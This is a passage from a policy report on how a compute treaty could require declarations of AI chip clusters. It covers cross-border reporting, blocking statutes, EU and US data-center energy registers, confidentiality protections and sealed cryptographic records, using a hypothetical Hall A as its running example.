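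Blocking statutes, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign laws or to give information to foreign authorities, are a more serious obstacle. The EU adopted one in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex, which do not include chip controls. France's broader 1968 statute bans the disclosure of economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, and individuals who violate it face up to six months in prison. But it makes an exception for treaties and international agreements, so a French subsidiary could probably give its parent's government a chip inventory if an AI treaty provided for this and France had joined.

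Host states may also protect the same facts under secrecy law. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and the fine can reach five million yuan (about $700,000). It is unclear whether a foreign office that collects treaty declarations counts as a law-enforcement body, so a careful company would assume it does. Swiss law makes it a crime to reveal a business secret to a foreign authority. In many countries the address of a data center that serves the military is classified.

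Home authorities can then order a parent company to disclose what its subsidiary may not reveal. American courts have treated companies in this position differently depending on how they behaved. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that a Swiss company's lawsuit should not be dismissed over its failure to produce bank records protected by Swiss law, because the company had tried in good faith to get permission to release them. By contrast, an American judge fined the company of Marc Rich, a commodity trader based in Switzerland, $50,000 a day from June 1983 for withholding documents from a tax investigation. That August the Swiss government seized the documents to keep them from leaving the country, but the fines continued and eventually came to about $21 million.

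A reporting statute can spare companies most of this. It could excuse a parent company that identifies the foreign law blocking disclosure, shows that it asked the host government for permission, and files all the records it holds at home. Those records would usually include purchase invoices and the value of the chips in its accounts, which might be enough to show that the subsidiary bought 16,000 chips. The statute should not excuse a parent that encouraged the host government to forbid disclosure or that moved its inventory abroad after the law passed.

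The treaty could remove the conflict between member states by providing that no secrecy law or blocking statute prevents an operator from filing with the national authority of the country where its chips are. Officials in that country would then decide what to send abroad. The parent company's government would receive the information from the host government, and no company would have to break one country's law to obey another's.

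### Territory first, with the parent as a backstop

A compute treaty could divide responsibility for clusters that cross national lines in three ways.

| Design | Who reports Hall A | If Malaysia is outside the treaty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial priority | The Malaysian subsidiary, to Malaysia | Nobody reports | Depends entirely on the host's competence and honesty |
| Parent-company backstop | The Canadian parent, to Canada, if Malaysia does not declare the hall | Canada still receives a report | Canada cannot inspect, and host law may forbid disclosure |
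| Exchange between authorities | The subsidiary to Malaysia, which shares the data with Canada | Nothing to exchange | Needs secure channels and some trust between governments |

Territorial priority should be the basis, because only the host state can enter the building to check a declaration. It also respects the sovereignty that European governments defended in 1982. But the host's failures would go unnoticed. If Malaysia's register listed 14,000 chips in Hall A, Canada would have no reason to suspect that 2,000 were missing.

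A parent company's report would provide that reason. Tax authorities already run a comparable system, under rules published in 2015 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The ultimate parent of a multinational group with annual revenue of at least 750 million euros reports the group's income, taxes and staff in each country to its home tax office, which sends the report to the other countries where the group operates. If the home country does not require the report or fails to share it, another country can demand it from the local subsidiary. For chips the order should be reversed, with the subsidiary filing first and the parent filing if the host country does not require or share the report.

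The tax rules also provide a usable test for identifying the ultimate parent. Broadly, it is the company at the top of the group that must combine its subsidiaries' finances with its own in one set of accounts. Auditors already check this, so the test is harder to manipulate than one based on "headquarters", which could mean the registered address, the chief executive's office or where the board meets. The test can miss a joint venture in which two companies each own half and neither includes the chips in its accounts, so the statute should require both owners to report the venture and name each other.

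American investment law is moving in a similar direction. The Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule open for comment until December 7, would require American persons to notify the government of certain transactions with foreign companies working on sensitive technologies. The existing program requires American parent companies to report such transactions by foreign companies they control. Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, reported on November 23 that President Trump was looking to ban American firms from building AI data centers abroad. Requiring those firms to report what they build abroad would be a far milder use of the same power over national companies.

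A parent company might object to filing twice for every hall, once through its subsidiary and once at home. When the host country is a state party, the home filing can be one line per site, giving the address, site number and total capacity. The full form, with serial numbers and connections, would be needed only for clusters in countries that had not joined or had missed their own deadline. A group with 40 halls in states parties would send its home authority a list of 40 lines every 90 days.

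For the comparison to work, authorities must also be able to ask each other questions. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges states to give each other "the appropriate form of legal assistance", but Article VII sets no deadline and does not define what is appropriate. Under NIS2, which is more specific, an authority may refuse a request for help only if it lacks the power, the request is disproportionate, or compliance would harm essential security interests, and it must consult the other authority before refusing. An AI treaty could adopt those grounds and add a deadline of perhaps 30 days. If Canada's list showed 16,000 chips for Hall A and Malaysia's register showed 14,000, Malaysia would have that long to send someone to check.

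The backstop fails if a group moves its ultimate parent to a country outside the treaty and its clusters are outside the treaty as well, because no state party then has jurisdiction over either. The American rule suggests a partial answer, because it is based on who uses the chips as well as who owns them. A state party could require any developer incorporated under its law to report a large block of computing it reserves abroad, whoever owns the building. That would reach a Canadian developer renting 4,000 chips in a country that had not joined. It would miss a cluster there if both the developer and the chips' owner were from outside the treaty, and states parties would have to look for that cluster with sales records and intelligence.

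## Building on existing data-center energy and security reporting

Many governments already require data centers to report their energy use, and some keep registers of them for cybersecurity. A state preparing for a compute treaty could add questions about AI chips to one of these forms instead of creating a new one. The work saved would depend largely on how well the existing systems function. The EU's energy database, the most developed of them, has had a difficult start.

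### The EU energy database

Article 12 of the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT equipment. Member states must require owners and operators to publish energy performance information every year, except for trade secrets and other confidential details. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt, so a state would need another way to identify its military clusters.

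The form itself is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). The operator files it through a national system if one exists, and otherwise directly with the Commission's database. The first filing was due on September 15, 2024. Since 2025 the deadline has been May 15, and each filing covers the previous calendar year. The operator gives:

- the site's name, type, municipality and opening month, with contact details for the owner and the operator;
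- installed IT power, floor area, and backup arrangements for power and cooling;
- the year's energy and water use, including renewable energy and reused heat;
- a performance score for the servers, and total storage capacity;
- the bandwidth of the lines into and out of the computer room, and the traffic on them.

An official reading Hall A's filing would learn who runs the hall, which municipality it is in, and that it has about 20.4 megawatts of equipment, but not that the equipment is for AI.

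The server score comes closest to a measure of computing capacity. It adds up results from SERT, a standard efficiency test designed mainly for ordinary processors. An H100 server has eight AI chips and two ordinary processors, so the score would mostly reflect the ordinary processors, which matter least to the treaty. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), in which consultants reviewed the first filings for the European Commission, also found that the score could not capture the performance of servers with graphics processors, which AI developers use.

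Operators also report installed power as a weighted average for the year, so the figure can understate a recent expansion. Suppose Hall A had 8,000 H100s until the end of September and then doubled to 16,000. The following May, its owner would report about 12.8 megawatts, although the hall had held 20.4 megawatts of equipment since October.

### How many operators filed

In the first round, 770 data centers filed reports, or 35 percent of an estimated 2,199 in the EU. The consultants' figures vary widely by country.

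| Country | Estimated data centers | Filed | Share | Filers above 10 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 22 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 16 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 1 |
| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% | 0 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 1 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 4 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 3 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 2 |
| All 27 members | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 55 |

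Six countries supplied no usable figures: Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Estonia did send data on three sites, but only as ranges.

The 35 percent is not a compliance rate, because the estimated total includes sites below 500 kilowatts, most of which do not have to file. The total also relies heavily on a commercial directory that data centers join voluntarily. No government could give the consultants a full count of its country's data centers. One directory lists 529 data centers in Germany, and using that count would lower the share that filed there from 73 to 63 percent. A treaty body would have the same difficulty judging whether a national declaration was complete.

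Some of the data was missing for temporary reasons. Operators had technical trouble with bulk uploads, Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. A spokesperson for the Irish energy department later said it was working with the industry and the Commission on improvements, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*. The problems with colocation will probably last longer. Landlords often could not see their tenants' figures or had signed confidentiality clauses that barred them from sharing them. The regulation lets a landlord collect the data through an anonymous internal system, which works for energy totals but not for a register that has to name the owner of each chip.

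Of the sites that did report, 76.8 percent passed the consultants' plausibility check. Some operators reported more energy use than their equipment could have consumed running at full power all year. The average site listed about 17,000 kilowatts of installed IT equipment, but average reported IT energy use was equivalent to a constant load of less than 1,800 kilowatts. Some operators had probably entered watts as kilowatts. If energy managers make such mistakes with power, a familiar quantity, a form that uses TPP will need automatic checks from the first day.

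Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that confidentiality concerns compromised the second round of EU reporting, in 2025. The institute, which advises and certifies data centers, credits the Netherlands with publishing its data first and most openly. Its analysis of the Dutch filings (Uptime Institute, 2025) found that 27 percent of the sites, which held 48 percent of the reported floor space, omitted their total and IT energy use. These sites were therefore larger than average, which suggests that operators of large clusters may also withhold data under a treaty.

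The EU is revising the system. The European Commission planned to adopt a package of data-center measures in the second quarter of 2026, including an efficiency rating for each site and preparatory work on minimum standards. Under a European Commission draft (2026), a label would show the site's name, type, operator and location. The standards would take until late 2027 or early 2028 to complete, according to Uptime Institute's *EU label and performance value proposals move ahead* (2025).

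The Commission's consultants have also recommended changes to the 2024 form, and the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) responded to these recommendations in December 2025. Revising the server score to include AI chips would also serve energy policy, since these chips account for much of the growth in electricity demand.

### National energy reporting in Germany and Japan

Germany's register covers more sites than the EU requires because the Energy Efficiency Act sets the reporting threshold at 300 kilowatts, enough to power about 235 H100s. Operators file by March 31, six weeks before the EU deadline, and the government passes the data to the European database. In the first round, 57 of the German filers were below the EU threshold of 500 kilowatts. Germany's threshold is still almost 15 times the power of the smallest cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would cover.

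Japan's energy conservation law requires a business to report every year if all its sites together use energy equivalent to at least 1,500 kiloliters of crude oil, roughly a constant electrical load of 700 kilowatts. A company with one AI server in each of 50 offices would have to include all 50 in its total. A compute law needs this kind of company-wide count, but the energy total would not separate the servers from the lights, elevators and air conditioning.

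### American energy surveys and bills

The United States does not yet have a mandatory national energy survey of data centers. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, launched three voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centers (EIA 2026). In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the agency described the pilots as a step toward a mandatory national survey (EIA 2026). The pilots covered electricity use, on-site generation, floor area, cooling and "server metrics".

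EIA proposed the national survey on November 27. Form EIA-872 would cover every data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 megawatt, enough for about 784 H100s. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects 1,400 filings a year, at an average of about 8.7 hours and $827 each. It is taking comments until January 26, 2027, and plans to start the survey that year. Its notice leaves open whether companies would have to respond, but EIA appears to have the power to require it. A 1974 statute lets the agency demand energy data from facilities that consume a lot of energy, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in the letter that prompted EIA's reply.

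Utilities may soon supply some of the same information. On December 1, Congress passed a bipartisan affordability and jobs act that requires the Energy Information Administration to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of the electricity industry, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Federal energy regulators have also approved a requirement that utilities list customers above 50 megawatts in a register of large loads, including on PJM, a grid that serves much of the eastern United States. These records would help a national authority because utilities have little reason to hide a customer.

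In June 2026, Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced a bill that would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the reports would cover the full range of a site's environmental impacts, and the agency could penalize operators that failed to report. An unsuccessful 2024 bill would have made reporting voluntary.

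The new bill counts a connected group of facilities as one site, so an operator could not avoid reporting by dividing a campus into several buildings. But the 50-megawatt threshold is very high for a compute treaty. If cooling and electrical losses add a quarter to the IT load, a site just under the threshold could hold about 31,000 H100s, or enough newer Blackwell chips to match the capacity of 60,000 H100s. The operator of the 30-megawatt example campus would not have to report it.

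Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act, introduced in October, would have EIA collect ownership details as well as energy and water use. It would also cover proposed data centers, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026). A treaty declaration needs both ownership details and plans for new data centers, which existing energy forms rarely include. This bill and Barragán's will both lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Barragán sits on one of the House committees that received her bill, and her party will control the House from January, so a new version would have a better chance of passing.

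### Security registers

The EU's network-security directive, NIS2, set up a registry of cloud providers and data-center companies at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Companies had until January 17, 2025, to give their national authority their name, type of service, contact details, internet address ranges and the countries they serve. They must also list the addresses of their main establishment and other legal offices in the EU, and report any change within three months. Hall A's Canadian owner would therefore enter the address of its Dublin office, but not the address of the hall near Amsterdam.

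NIS2 does not treat a company as a data-center provider if it runs a data center only for its own use. An AI developer that trained models on its own chips might therefore not appear in the NIS2 registry, though it would be among the companies a treaty body would most want to know about.

The British government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and the House of Commons gave it a second reading in January 2026. As introduced, the bill puts data centers that serve outside customers under security regulation if they have at least 1 megawatt of IT capacity, but sets the threshold at 10 megawatts for a company's own data center. That difference makes sense for protecting essential services, because a failure at a shared site affects many businesses. In a compute law it would be a serious gap, because a developer could keep about 15,000 H100-equivalents of Blackwell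 chips in its own building without reaching 10 megawatts.

### What a declaration would still need

The table compares the declaration form for Hall A with three of these systems. The American column uses the topics of the 2026 pilots, because EIA has not published the questions for its national survey.

| Declaration field | EU energy database | US pilot surveys | NIS2 registry |
|---|---|---|---|
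| Location | Municipality | Site within the surveyed region | Company's legal offices |
| Owner | Owner of the data center, but not of the chips | Not a listed topic | No |
| Operator | Name and contact details | The company surveyed | Name and contact details |
| Chip type and count | No, only a combined server score | "Server metrics" | No |
| Serial numbers | No | Not a listed topic | No |
| Interconnect | Bandwidth into and out of the room | Not a listed topic | No |
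| Power | Installed IT power and yearly energy use | Yearly electricity use and efficiency | No |
| Planned changes | No | Not a listed topic | No |

The location fields identify only the municipality, which can contain dozens of data centers, and an inspector needs a street address. The EU bandwidth figure is somewhat useful because officials can compare it with the draft treaty's network limit of 25 gigabits per second, or about 3.1 gigabytes per second, the unit on the EU form. A site far above that limit might be able to share a training run with another site. But the operator reports only total bandwidth, so officials would not know where the lines go or how fast the chips inside the hall can exchange data.

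### Why power is a weak measure of AI capacity

Power is the field that governments collect most reliably, but it is not enough on its own to estimate a site's chips. If a site draws 30 megawatts at the meter, and cooling and electrical losses add a quarter to the IT load, 24 megawatts are left for the machines. The computing capacity that those 24 megawatts support depends almost entirely on which chips the owner bought.

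| Equipment | IT power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents on 24 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers with no AI chips | Not applicable | 0 |
| Nvidia A100 servers, sold from 2020 | About 2.6 kilowatts | About 9,300 |
| H100 servers | 1.275 kilowatts | About 18,800 |
| Blackwell racks | About 0.67 kilowatts | About 36,000 |

Differences in building efficiency widen the range. An old site whose cooling and losses add half to the IT load has only 20 megawatts for its machines, enough for A100s equivalent to about 7,800 H100s. A very efficient site, where cooling and losses add a tenth, has about 27 megawatts, enough for Blackwell chips equivalent to about 41,000 H100s. The same meter reading can therefore correspond to AI capacities that differ fivefold, even if officials know that every machine in the building is for AI. Chips more efficient than Blackwell will raise the upper end.

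The error would also grow over time at a single site. An owner could replace 18,800 H100s with Blackwell racks and nearly double the hall's computing capacity without using more electricity, so an official who monitored only electricity use would miss the change.

Grid records can also overstate or understate a data center's power demand. A new data center may reserve 30 megawatts years before its building is full. Another may run partly on its own gas turbines, so the utility sees only some of its demand. EIA's pilots included questions about on-site generation, and a national authority that relied on utility data would need to ask about it too.

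Power data is more useful for setting an upper limit on a site's computing capacity and for finding undeclared sites. A 30-megawatt building could not run 100,000 H100-equivalents on Blackwell chips, which would need about 67 megawatts before cooling. If a building draws 30 megawatts and its owner has declared nothing, an official has good reason to contact the owner. This method cannot find clusters near the draft treaty's threshold, which draw only about 20 kilowatts.

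### One form or two

Adding questions about chips to an existing energy form saves the government from building another database, and operators already have accounts on the reporting system and staff who know the deadlines. Because American voters worry about electricity bills, legislators may also find it easier to support a few extra survey questions than a new law to implement an arms-control treaty.

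Building on energy reports would save operators little work, however. The energy form and the treaty declaration share little more than the site's name, location, operator and power, which take a few minutes to enter. Most of the work in a declaration is keeping an inventory of chips and serial numbers, which an operator must do whichever form it uses. Energy reports are also annual, while the draft treaty calls for an update every 90 days, so about three updates in four would fall outside the energy cycle.

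The thresholds differ even more. If the EU lowered its reporting threshold from 500 to 20 kilowatts to cover small AI clusters, a hospital with three AI servers would have to measure the temperature of its waste heat. A form with separate thresholds for energy and chips would avoid this, but it would in effect be two forms on the same website.

Confidentiality law limits how the government could reuse the answers. EIA plans to collect Form EIA-872 under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, which requires an agency that promises confidentiality to use the answers only for statistics unless the respondent consents to another use. EIA could publish the total power of Virginia's data centers, but it could not give the Commerce Department the figures for a single data center to check a declaration. Congress could change the rule for future surveys, but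 statisticians would probably object, because companies answer more candidly when they know regulators will not see the form.

EU law is slightly more flexible but still restrictive. Each member state can see every filing from its territory, and the Commission can see the filings from all member states. Both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential, and the only reuse the regulation provides for is of aggregated data, for European statistics. The Commission wrote the form under a power to create a sustainability rating, so even adding the chip questions to the existing form would probably require legislation by the Council and the European Parliament.

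The offices that run energy reporting are also not well suited to the job. EIA produces statistics, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates pollution, and neither normally deals with an arms-control organization. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already collects chemical declarations and works with TPP. An energy agency would have to learn to do both, or pass its data to an office that could interpret it.

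The most serious risk is that opposition to the chip questions would also damage energy reporting. In early 2024, EIA began an emergency mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners that included a count of installed equipment, according to Uptime Institute. A mining company and a Texas trade group sued, arguing that EIA had skipped the normal public comment period. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey, and within weeks EIA agreed to abandon it and destroy the answers it had received. No court decided whether EIA could require a count of machines. If a similar lawsuit stopped a combined form, the government would lose its electricity data along with its chip register.

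A separate declaration that draws on existing records would avoid most of these problems. The implementing legislation could give each data center one site number for every government form, so that officials could match an energy filing to a declaration. It could also let the energy office send the national authority a list of sites with their addresses, operators and installed power, but nothing about water, heat or renewable energy. The authority would write to the operator of any large site on the list for which no declaration had been filed. The law should bar transfers in the other direction, so that operators need not fear that their chip inventories will reach the officials who set their electricity charges.

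In the United States, the confidentiality law would keep Form EIA-872 data out of this exchange unless Congress amended the law or operators consented, perhaps by ticking a box on the form. The utilities' reports would be a better source, because EIA already publishes most of what they file on Form 861. If an operator refused consent, the authority could still compare its declaration with the utility's figures, though the refusal itself would not prove that the operator was hiding anything.

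## Protecting commercially sensitive information in declarations

A declaration combines information that a company normally keeps in separate files, such as its chip inventory, building plans and next hardware order. Companies will more readily accept the duty to file if they know who will read their declarations. But the state could not keep a promise of total secrecy once it reported to the treaty body.

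### What a company could lose

If a rival learned that the AI developer in Hall A rents 4,000 H100-equivalents there, it could use Scher and colleagues' estimate of an H100's useful speed to work out how much computing the developer can do. The answer is about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days, which limits the size of any model the developer could train there in that time. Disclosure would hurt the developer even though the cloud provider filed the form. It could also hurt the provider. Customers who knew that nobody had reserved the other 12,000 chips would ask for a discount, and a competitor who saw 8,000 chips on order for March could cut its prices in February.

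Criminals and spies would want other details from a declaration. An eight-chip H100 server cost roughly $250,000 in 2025, so a thief would value a list of rack positions. A saboteur would want the location of the power supply, and a foreign intelligence service would want to know which developer uses which hall.

Baker and colleagues define confidentiality in AI verification as protecting sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code". A hardware declaration contains none of these, but some hardware details are much more sensitive than others.

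| Sensitivity | Information | Who could exploit it | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Operator, owner, municipality | Few people, since much of it is already public | Anyone, for large sites |
| Moderate | Street address, power demand, approximate capacity | Saboteurs, some competitors | National authority and treaty body |
| High | Exact chip models and counts, network links | Competitors, foreign intelligence | Officials who check that site |
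| Very high | Rack positions, chips on order, blocks reserved for one customer | Thieves, competitors, investors | A few named officials |
| Highest | Customers' names and workloads | All of the above | Nobody, without a separate legal power |

American chemical regulations also protect information field by field. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) protects almost every field on the forms for a Schedule 1 facility, according to BIS's *Confidential Business Information*. It protects none on the standard form that an acetone factory files. A company that disagrees can attach a letter identifying the sensitive information and explaining why it is sensitive.

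### Collecting less and classifying the rest

Sensitive information is safest when it stays at the facility. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets the OPCW require only the minimum information it needs. Inspectors may not record unrelated things they see, and plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one facility can stay locked up there. A compute law could likewise keep a data hall's rack plan on site, since inspectors need it to find a chip but officials in the capital don't.

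The American implementing statute also limits what companies must report. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* exempts mixtures containing less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. It also directs agencies not to require duplicate reports. A compute law could similarly exempt the ordinary processors in each server, since they do not count toward the treaty's threshold.

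Officials then have to decide how strictly to protect the remaining information. Under the Confidentiality Annex, information is confidential if the state that supplied it designates it so, or if the OPCW's director-general judges that a leak could damage that state or the convention. The OPCW classifies confidential information as restricted, protected or highly protected. *Section M* (2008), part of the OPCW's handbook on declarations, ties the protection to the level. American policy is to mark all facility information in declarations, including the acetone factory's form, as "protected", and some of what inspectors see as "highly protected".

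Marking everything alike is simple, but it doesn't show staff what matters most. The annex also calls for criteria on how long information should stay confidential, which would be especially useful for computing. An order for 8,000 chips is very sensitive at first but much less so once the company has installed the chips and told investors about them.

### Who may see a filing in the United States

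The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records. The chemical-weapons statute bars officials from releasing confidential business information in response, with several exceptions:

- The OPCW and other states parties receive the information that the convention entitles them to.
- A congressional committee with jurisdiction can obtain it if its chair or senior minority member asks in writing. Members and staff may not pass it on unless the law requires or authorizes this.
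- Other federal agencies can use it to enforce the statute "or any other law".
- Officials can use it in legal proceedings, where they must protect it as far as practicable. Hearings in BIS enforcement cases are normally closed.
- The government can release it in the national interest. It must normally give the company 30 days' notice and a hearing if the company objects, and tell it the outcome at least 10 days before the release. It can skip the notice for reasons of national security or law enforcement.

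In a compute law, the exception for "any other law" would probably cause the most argument. Customs officers could use a register of serial numbers to look for smuggled chips, and tax inspectors could compare it with the equipment a company claims to own. These uses are legitimate, but they give a company with an unrelated legal problem a reason not to file. Congress could limit the exception to enforcing the treaty and prosecuting serious crimes. Export-control officials would object, with some justification, because BIS would probably run both the export controls and the declaration system.

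The exemption also protects only business secrets. A floor plan can be dangerous to release even if it has no commercial value, so a compute law should list security information as a separate protected category.

OPCW staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work, and each job description must specify what access the post requires. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there. Where it can, it must also store data in a form that does not directly identify the facility.

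The annex does not mention access logs, but a national authority should record who opens each file, when and why. If Hall A's file leaked, investigators might then start with a list of six people instead of sixty.

### Rival governments inside the treaty body

Companies have good reason to worry about what happens to a declaration after their government sends it abroad. Under the Confidentiality Annex, states parties "shall be routinely provided" with the data they need to be confident that others are complying, including annual declarations. BIS describes a somewhat narrower practice, in which the OPCW may share certain confidential information when another state asks.

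A receiving state must protect the information according to its confidentiality level and explain its safeguards on request, but its domestic law may be weak. According to the OPCW, 127 of the 193 states parties had reported full confidentiality provisions by July 2025, up from 94 in 2013. Another 9 had reported partial provisions, and 57 had reported none. Some of those 57 may have no chemical plants to declare, but they can still receive other countries' declarations.

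If a compute treaty let governments read each other's declarations, the Chinese government could read the entry for an American cluster, and vice versa. *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*, an article in the website version of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, directs the treaty body to take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets. Inspectors may give the Executive Council only information pertinent to the treaty. The article does not specify whether other governments may read individual entries in the chip register.

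The treaty could give member governments only national totals and the results of checks. That would protect companies fairly well, but each government would have to trust the treaty body's staff to notice a rival's false entry, and the United States and China might both refuse. As a compromise, a government could request one site's entry at a time, giving a reason that the host state can see. Reading a rival's whole register would take hundreds of requests, and the host state would know about each one.

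Secrecy rules also need an exception for whistleblowers. A technician who told the treaty body that Hall A's form omitted 2,000 chips would reveal confidential business information. The draft article would void any contract term that limits such reports. National law would also have to exempt these reports from its penalties for leaks.

### Punishing leaks and paying for them

OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The director-general must investigate a suspected breach and discipline anyone responsible, and may waive that person's legal immunity if the breach is serious. But under the annex, the organization "shall not be held liable" for leaks by its staff, so a company whose secrets leaked could not expect the OPCW to compensate it.

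Congress dealt with both problems in the implementing statute. A current or former federal official who willfully discloses protected business information can go to prison for up to five years and forfeit property. The same rule applies to OPCW staff, though a prosecutor might first need the director-general to waive their immunity. The word "willfully" probably does not cover an official who leaves a laptop on a train, so a compute law should also punish serious carelessness, perhaps with dismissal or a fine.

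The statute lets a company claim compensation from the US government, even if an international inspector caused the loss. Under the U.S. Code, the company must give notice a year before filing a claim for taken property, and the State Department spends that year seeking redress through diplomacy. The company must then present evidence that, if unrebutted, would show that OPCW staff disclosed or took its information without authorization. If it does, the government must disprove the claim. The court considers, among other things, how valuable the information was and whether others could already obtain it.

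The United States then tries to recover the money. It must impose sanctions for at least ten years on a foreign leaker whose actions made the United States liable, and on foreign companies that knowingly helped. A government that knowingly helped faces at least five years of sanctions, which the president can waive for national security. The United States can also bar entry to a leaker whose disclosure caused an American financial loss, and to the leaker's spouse and minor children.

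The American model appears generous to companies, but Hall A's owner would have trouble proving that a treaty official was the source of a leak, because its supplier, lender and landlord may also know how many chips it bought. A year's wait is also long when a chip count may lose most of its commercial value within months. Smaller countries would find the model hard to copy because, although they could promise compensation, perhaps up to a fixed limit, few could credibly threaten a foreign government with sanctions.

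### The European dispute over site data

The EU's energy rules for data centers make totals public but keep each site's figures secret. The European Commission explains in its 2024 regulation that the underlying directive protects trade secrets and calls for a public database "on an aggregated level". Article 5 of the regulation goes further and treats all information about an individual data center as commercially confidential, so a site's water use gets the same protection as its owner's most sensitive figures.

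*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces this clause to comments from Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope. The Commission's December 2023 draft provided for publication in aggregated form. In early 2024 both organizations proposed the same new article, which would also block freedom-of-information requests. The final text in March followed it almost word for word. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* sets the two passages side by side. The Commission denied copying the proposal verbatim, according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). Microsoft told Schmidt and Joyner that it supports greater transparency while protecting confidential business information.

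Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, argued that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause unlawful and asked the Commission to delete it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

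People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that it feared operators would stop reporting if it published their figures. This is plausible, but even with secrecy, only about a third of the estimated total filed in the first round. Nobody knows how many would have filed without the confidentiality clause.

The Commission has since moved partway toward disclosure. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* describes a draft that would exempt information on a new public label from the secrecy clause. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) reports that, under a July draft, each site's label would grade its energy and water efficiency from A to G and show how it sources its energy. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* followed on September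 21. The Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinize it, and the first labels were expected in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

A compute law could face the same dispute because operators would have to report power demand on the form, and a court might consider that environmental information. If one clause made the whole form secret, a successful challenge could also remove protection from the chip counts. The American method of listing protected fields is safer because a court could order the release of the power figure and keep the other fields protected.

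### Filing a sealed record

Cryptography could let an operator commit itself to a detailed record without showing it to anyone yet. The operator files a cryptographic commitment, a short digital fingerprint of the record, and reveals the record itself only during an inspection. For Hall A this would work as follows:

1. The owner writes the full inventory, with every serial number and rack position, and adds a long random number.
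2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. With the common SHA-256 formula the string has 64 characters. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backward from the string to the file.
3. It sends the string to the national authority along with the address and total capacity. The authority records the date and forwards the string to the treaty body.
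4. When inspectors arrive, the owner gives them the file and the random number. They run the formula themselves and check that the result matches the string on record.
5. They compare the inventory with the chips in the racks.

The random number prevents anyone from confirming a guess about the record. Without it, someone who suspected that a Hall B tenant had installed a particular server could write out the likely record, run the formula and see whether the strings matched.

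The owner doesn't have to reveal the whole file. Hall A has 2,000 servers if all its chips are H100s. The owner could make a fingerprint from each server's record and a random number, then combine the fingerprints in pairs repeatedly until one remained. It would file only that last fingerprint. To open one server's record, it would give inspectors the record, its random number and 11 other fingerprints. Inspectors could then recalculate the filed fingerprint while the other 1,999 records stayed sealed.

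Sealing would also help with colocation. Under a compute law, each tenant in Hall B could give the landlord a sealed record to forward, so a landlord that also rents out chips would not see its competitors' inventories. EU energy rules let landlords use an anonymous system for tenants' figures, partly to prevent anti-competitive behavior, but by August 2024 the Commission had not explained how the system should work, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024).

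A matching fingerprint proves that the operator settled on this record by the filing date and has not changed it since, but not that the record was true. An operator who leaves 2,000 chips out of the inventory still gets a valid fingerprint.

Random checks can expose some false records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1 percent of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. In Hall A, that would be 16 false entries among 16,000. But inspectors who choose entries from the inventory can discover only that a declared chip is missing or different. To find an undeclared chip, they have to choose chips from the racks and look them up in the inventory. Neither method can find chips in another building that the owner never declared.

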